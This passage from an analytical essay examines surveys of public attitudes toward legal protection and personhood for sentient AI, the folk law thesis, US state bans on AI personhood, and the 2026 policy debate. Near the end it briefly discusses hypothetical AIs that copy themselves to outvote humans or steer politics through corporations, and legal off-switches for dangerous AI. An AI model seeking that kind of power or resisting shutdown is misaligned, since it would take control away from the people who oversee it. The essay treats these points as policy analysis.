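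The wording and the answer scales are the likelier causes of this gap, since recruitment through different platforms cannot explain it and the surveys were only about six months apart. The gap of 26 points is more than three times the rise in support for a ban that AIMS recorded between 2021 and 2024. Support for legal status may have grown since 2021, but these surveys do not establish that it has, because the few points between Martínez and Winter's endorsement rates and the AIMS figure on legal rights could also come from differences in wording and scales.

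The way a survey describes the AI may also affect the answers. Dreksler and colleagues caution that emphasising pleasure and pain, instead of experience in general, may make people more sceptical that an AI could have subjective experience. Martínez and Winter defined sentience by those two feelings. Their definition suits the philosophical argument they wanted to test, but it may have made respondents more doubtful that an AI could be sentient.

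### Which features of an AI matter to people

Qualities other than sentience might also lead people to favour rights for an AI. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, asked 439 people about 20 possible rights for robots and 21 possible reasons for granting them. The reasons included the ability to feel pain, make rational decisions, use language and act independently. The answers about reasons fell into two clusters, which De Graaf and colleagues call cognition and compassion. People's willingness to grant rights depended on their beliefs about robots' ability, now or in the future, both to think and to feel.

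Their respondents also distinguished sharply between rights, and were more willing to let robots have energy and updates than to let them vote or own property. Answers to a question about "legal rights" in general therefore depend heavily on which rights respondents have in mind, and a question about lawsuits covers only one kind of right.

De Graaf and colleagues measured beliefs about robots without changing them, so their results do not show which beliefs cause which attitudes. People who already favour robot rights may credit robots with richer minds. An experiment can avoid this problem by describing different AIs to randomly chosen groups of people. Pauketat reports that the Sentience Institute has designed such an experiment to separate the effects of sentience from those of autonomy, the capacity to act independently. It is based on the idea that people may react differently to an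 AI agent that carries out tasks by itself than to a companion that recognises and expresses emotions.

Martínez and Winter told respondents that the AI could feel, but not how intelligent, independent or powerful it was, and many probably pictured a machine that was all three. Some may have opposed its right to sue because its feelings did not matter to them, and others because they were afraid of it. The survey could not distinguish these reasons. Fear is a serious possibility, since 59% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14% disagreed. Sentience could increase sympathy for an AI while reducing support for giving it legal powers. Testing this would require four versions of the 2021 questionnaire, describing an AI that is sentient, autonomous, both or neither.

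## What public opinion can tell lawmakers about sentient AI

The survey's figures describe what people want, but lawmakers need a further premise to conclude from them that the law should change. At the end of *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter discuss one such premise, the folk law thesis, which holds that ordinary people's judgements should inform legal doctrine and policy. It is also called the Democratic If-then Approach, a name that makes the condition explicit: if lay attitudes should shape the law, then certain reforms follow from the survey. Martínez and Winter present their study as mainly descriptive and leave open whether lay attitudes should shape the law.

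### Should lay opinion shape the law?

The case for the folk law thesis is democratic. People have to live under the law and pay for its enforcement, so they have a claim to a say in what it protects. Elections give them a say, but few voters choose a candidate for a position on sentient AI, so a survey can reveal opinions that election results do not. In *Should Robots Have Standing?*, the editorial for the journal issue that included the survey, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) also write that legal scholars and moral philosophers should not settle the status of robots alone.

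One objection to relying on public opinion is that whether a particular AI feels pain is a factual question, and the answer does not depend on how many people think it does. The survey avoided this problem by telling respondents to assume sentience, but lawmakers cannot simply assume it. Whether a sentient AI deserves legal protection is a moral question, and majorities can be wrong about morality. The law once denied full personhood to slaves and women, and a poll of the people who then held political power might well have supported that. A poll about sentient AI similarly leaves out the beings whose protection is at stake.

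A defender of the thesis can reply that public opinion may inform the law without deciding it. Constitutional rights already protect minorities from majorities in countries where public opinion otherwise has a lot of influence. Leaving the question to legal experts would not clearly help sentient AI either, because the legal academics Martínez and Winter surveyed also put it last for legal standing.

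Another objection to experimental jurisprudence is that many legal terms are technical. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange, and a survey of what laypeople mean by the word would be of little use to a judge. "Person" may be another such term. But courts often read the words of a statute in their ordinary sense, so evidence about ordinary meaning can matter. The objection is strongest against the survey's personhood results, because no single meaning of "person" fits the answers. It is much weaker against the ratings of general legal protection, which did not depend on a technical term.

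Public opinion can also change after a law based on it has passed. A reader made this point in a comment on Martínez and Winter's 2022 post for Verfassungsblog, using attitudes to homosexual relationships and drugs as examples. The post was about future generations, but the point applies at least as well to AI, which most respondents to the 2021 survey had probably thought about very little. This is a reason to prefer laws that a later legislature can easily revise.

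### The two policy conclusions

Martínez and Winter conclude that if the folk law thesis is right, legal institutions should increase the protection of sentient AI "well beyond the current level", but by some means other than personhood or standing, because most respondents endorsed neither.

Any positive gap between desired and current protection would support the conclusion about more protection, and the average gap was 26 points. But a desired rating of about 50 does not correspond to any particular law. Respondents also rated the current protection of unions at about 50, yet the protections of labour law would not spare an AI pain.

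The conclusion about legal means is less certain, because some respondents who did not endorse personhood or standing may have been undecided. A lawmaker could take their answers as a reason to wait.

Anyone who applies the folk law thesis to sentient AI must also apply it to the other groups in the survey. About 54% of respondents endorsed personhood for the environment, and 60.5% thought it should be able to sue. Respondents also wanted legal protection for corporations to fall by about 32 points. A lawmaker who cites the survey against personhood for AI but ignores its results on the environment and corporations is relying on some principle other than the folk law thesis.

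### Protection without personhood

Animal cruelty law shows how the state can protect something that is neither a legal person nor a plaintiff. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, enacted in 2023, excludes "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" from the legal term "person", but the state still protects animals from cruelty. According to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Protection Laws of North Dakota* (2023), a licensed vet who reasonably believes that someone has treated an animal cruelly must notify law enforcement and may keep custody of the animal. The state board of animal health maintains a list of vets trained to help with criminal investigations. All these duties fall on people, and no one has to bring a case in the animal's name.

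A legislature could write a similar rule for sentient AI. The rule could make it an offence to cause such an AI severe pain without good reason. Companies would need a licence to run these systems, and engineers who saw signs of suffering would have to report them to a public agency. The agency could inspect the systems, order changes and fine the company. The AI would not own property, sign contracts or appear in court as a party. This rule would be consistent with both of Martínez and Winter's conclusions.

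It would also leave no one able to sue on the AI's behalf if the agency lacked staff or grew too close to the companies. Standing would solve this problem, and a legislature could partly make up for its absence by allowing a welfare charity to take the agency to court. Recognising the offence would be even harder, because scientists have no agreed test for pain in an AI, whereas a vet can examine an injured dog.

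Martínez and Winter did not ask about any rule of this kind, and they leave the search for suitable mechanisms to later research. Some respondents who wanted more protection might oppose a licensing scheme once they knew its cost, while some who rejected personhood might welcome it.

### How the survey has been used

Martínez and Winter have made the most ambitious use of the data, but on a different subject. In their Verfassungsblog post, they combined the public survey with their survey of legal academics to argue that legal longtermism, the view that the law ought to protect the far future, is common sense. They ended by calling it "a democratic mandate". When they wrote about AI a year earlier, they had made any policy conclusion depend on accepting the folk law thesis, but they set no such condition in the post.

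If a gap between desired and current protection counts as a mandate, the same data show one for sentient AI and a larger one, in points, for the environment. Martínez and Winter have some grounds for treating future people differently. They found agreement across political and other demographic groups on protecting future people, and say agreement on protecting other groups was less clear. Of the legal academics they surveyed, 74.5% also agreed that the law could feasibly and predictably influence the world at least 100 years from now. The public survey has no comparable evidence that the law could protect a sentient AI effectively. But only 41% of the public thought far-future people should be able to sue, so any mandate for them, too, is for protection in general and leaves the legal form open.

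Martínez and Winter (2023) make the same case at greater length in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, citing several empirical studies. They say that experts and laypeople widely endorse the principles of legal longtermism, regardless of gender, culture or politics.

In their editorial, Gunkel and colleagues interpret the survey more negatively. They report that only a third of respondents endorsed personhood and standing for sentient AI, "meaning that the majority" did not favour "granting legal protections to intelligent artifacts". This goes beyond the data in two ways. First, it treats a result about personhood and standing as a result about legal protection as a whole, although respondents wanted more protection for sentient AI than they thought it had. The wording of the survey's own abstract makes this mistake easy to make. Second, it extends a result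 about AI that can feel to any intelligent machine.

The paper has had a modest influence, with 20 citations listed on its Frontiers page in March 2026. *AI rights will divide us*, an essay on how a conflict over the status of AI might develop, discusses what laypeople think. It cites the AIMS figure on legal rights and De Graaf and colleagues' work on robots, but not Martínez and Winter's survey. Winter is among the many people thanked for discussions and comments, so the omission is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the survey. AIMS repeats its questions, which is a good reason to choose it for a recent figure on legal rights.

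### State laws on AI personhood

Four American states had banned legal personhood for AI by September 2026, and legislators in twelve states had introduced bills on the subject since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

Idaho was the first state to bar AI from legal personhood. Its governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022, according to BillTrack50, and Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) prohibits the state from granting personhood to environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 with a new definition of "person". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI among eleven entries, which also include plants, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, covers only technology. According to FastDemocracy's summary, it excludes AI, algorithms,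 software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". The Tennessee House passed it by 93 votes to 2.

The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah provisions make no exception for an AI that can feel, and the summary of Tennessee's law mentions none. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person. A Utah court therefore could not recognise an AI as a person while the law stands, even with proof that the AI was in pain. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) describes the law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) in The Regulatory Review.

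These laws match the survey on AI, since most respondents did not endorse personhood for it. But Idaho, North Dakota and Utah also rule out personhood for the environment, which 54% of respondents endorsed. The survey was national, however, and the paper gives no results by state.

A state can deny AI personhood and still protect its welfare, as North Dakota does with animals. Some newer bills would make such protection harder. The Regulatory Review quotes an Ohio bill under which no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness", and a Missouri bill that declares AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. If Missouri adopted that wording, a state rule against cruelty to sentient AI would not apply to any AI system. The law would block both the general protection that respondents wanted and the legal status that most did not endorse.

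Not every popular bill becomes law. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* lists no action after a step in the Senate on 21 April. By June the sponsor was looking for ways to bring back some of his ideas on AI (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and that no one can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

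Sponsors have given different reasons for these measures. North Dakota's sponsor told Bloomberg Law that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress" (*Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*). Tennessee House Republicans cited robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office (*Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Ohio's sponsor appealed to the belief that only humans bear God's image. Liebman interprets the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood to animals, nature and AI (*Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). There is no sign that Martínez and Winter's survey influenced any of these laws.

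Many of the bills share almost identical text, and they have met virtually no organised opposition, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills. Few legislators had heard arguments against the bills, so large majorities in a legislature are weak evidence of considered public opinion on sentient AI.

### The debate over personhood in 2026

In *The Rights Monster*, published in November, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make one of the most detailed cases against AI personhood. They distinguish natural personhood, which humans have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which the law gives to corporations for practical reasons.

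For natural personhood, Hoel and Aguirre require a single subject whose good and bad experiences continue over time, as well as a capacity for pleasure and pain. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if the networks were, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because frontier systems behave more like swarms than individuals. A respondent who believed that a sentient AI could suffer, but did not call it a person, could have had something like this in mind. The survey described the AI's feelings but not whether it had a lasting identity.

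They object to juristic personhood because of the power it could give AIs. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that AIs with the vote would soon outnumber human voters, since anyone with enough computers can copy an AI. Hoel also warns about proposals in Delaware for companies run entirely by AI. American companies can already spend money to influence elections, so an AI in control of one could do so without legally being a person. None of the four state bans clearly prevents this because, as AI Frontiers points out, they do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation.

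Hoel and Aguirre recommend human control over AI systems and a register of AIs. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers succeeded, the sentient AI that Martínez and Winter asked about would never exist. That might suit the majority of Americans in the AIMS surveys who supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

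Other opponents worry more about companies than about machines. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to corporate rights, which they say have weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. The company argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply to it because it offered a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument. The case did not test rights for a machine, because the company invoked its users' rights, but it shows why a company might find machine rights useful.

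Supporters of some form of personhood also appeal to accountability. According to AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. If an AI agent had its own goals and needed money or computing power to pursue them, a court could punish it by taking those resources away. Whether this would work does not depend on whether the AI could feel. The risk is that a company would let an AI with few assets take the blame for harm the company had caused. AI Frontiers acknowledges this risk and does not think today's large language models should receive personhood. It prefers narrow bans, such as on voting or marriage, to a ban on every kind of legal status.

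The survey provides little evidence about this dispute because it had no questions about whether an AI should own assets or pay fines. Concern for human safety could lead someone to oppose giving an AI the right to sue and also to support making it liable.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, respond to the fear that giving AIs rights would prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous one. They argue that even an AI with the fundamental rights of a natural person could be subject to a mandatory off-switch under American law, because courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others. The shutdown would be reversible and preserve the system's data; permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They do not advocate giving rights to current systems or creating systems that would deserve them. Their proposal deals better with a single dangerous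 AI than with Hoel's worry about large numbers of AIs that obey the law, acquire property and spend money on politics.

In The Regulatory Review, Rost objects that none of the state bans on AI personhood expires automatically or provides for a scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma could have banned AI personhood for ten years and then required legislators to vote again, or required a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. He also points to the United Kingdom, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops. Any of these arrangements would let a legislature follow current public opinion on personhood without binding a later public that may know much more about whether AI can feel.
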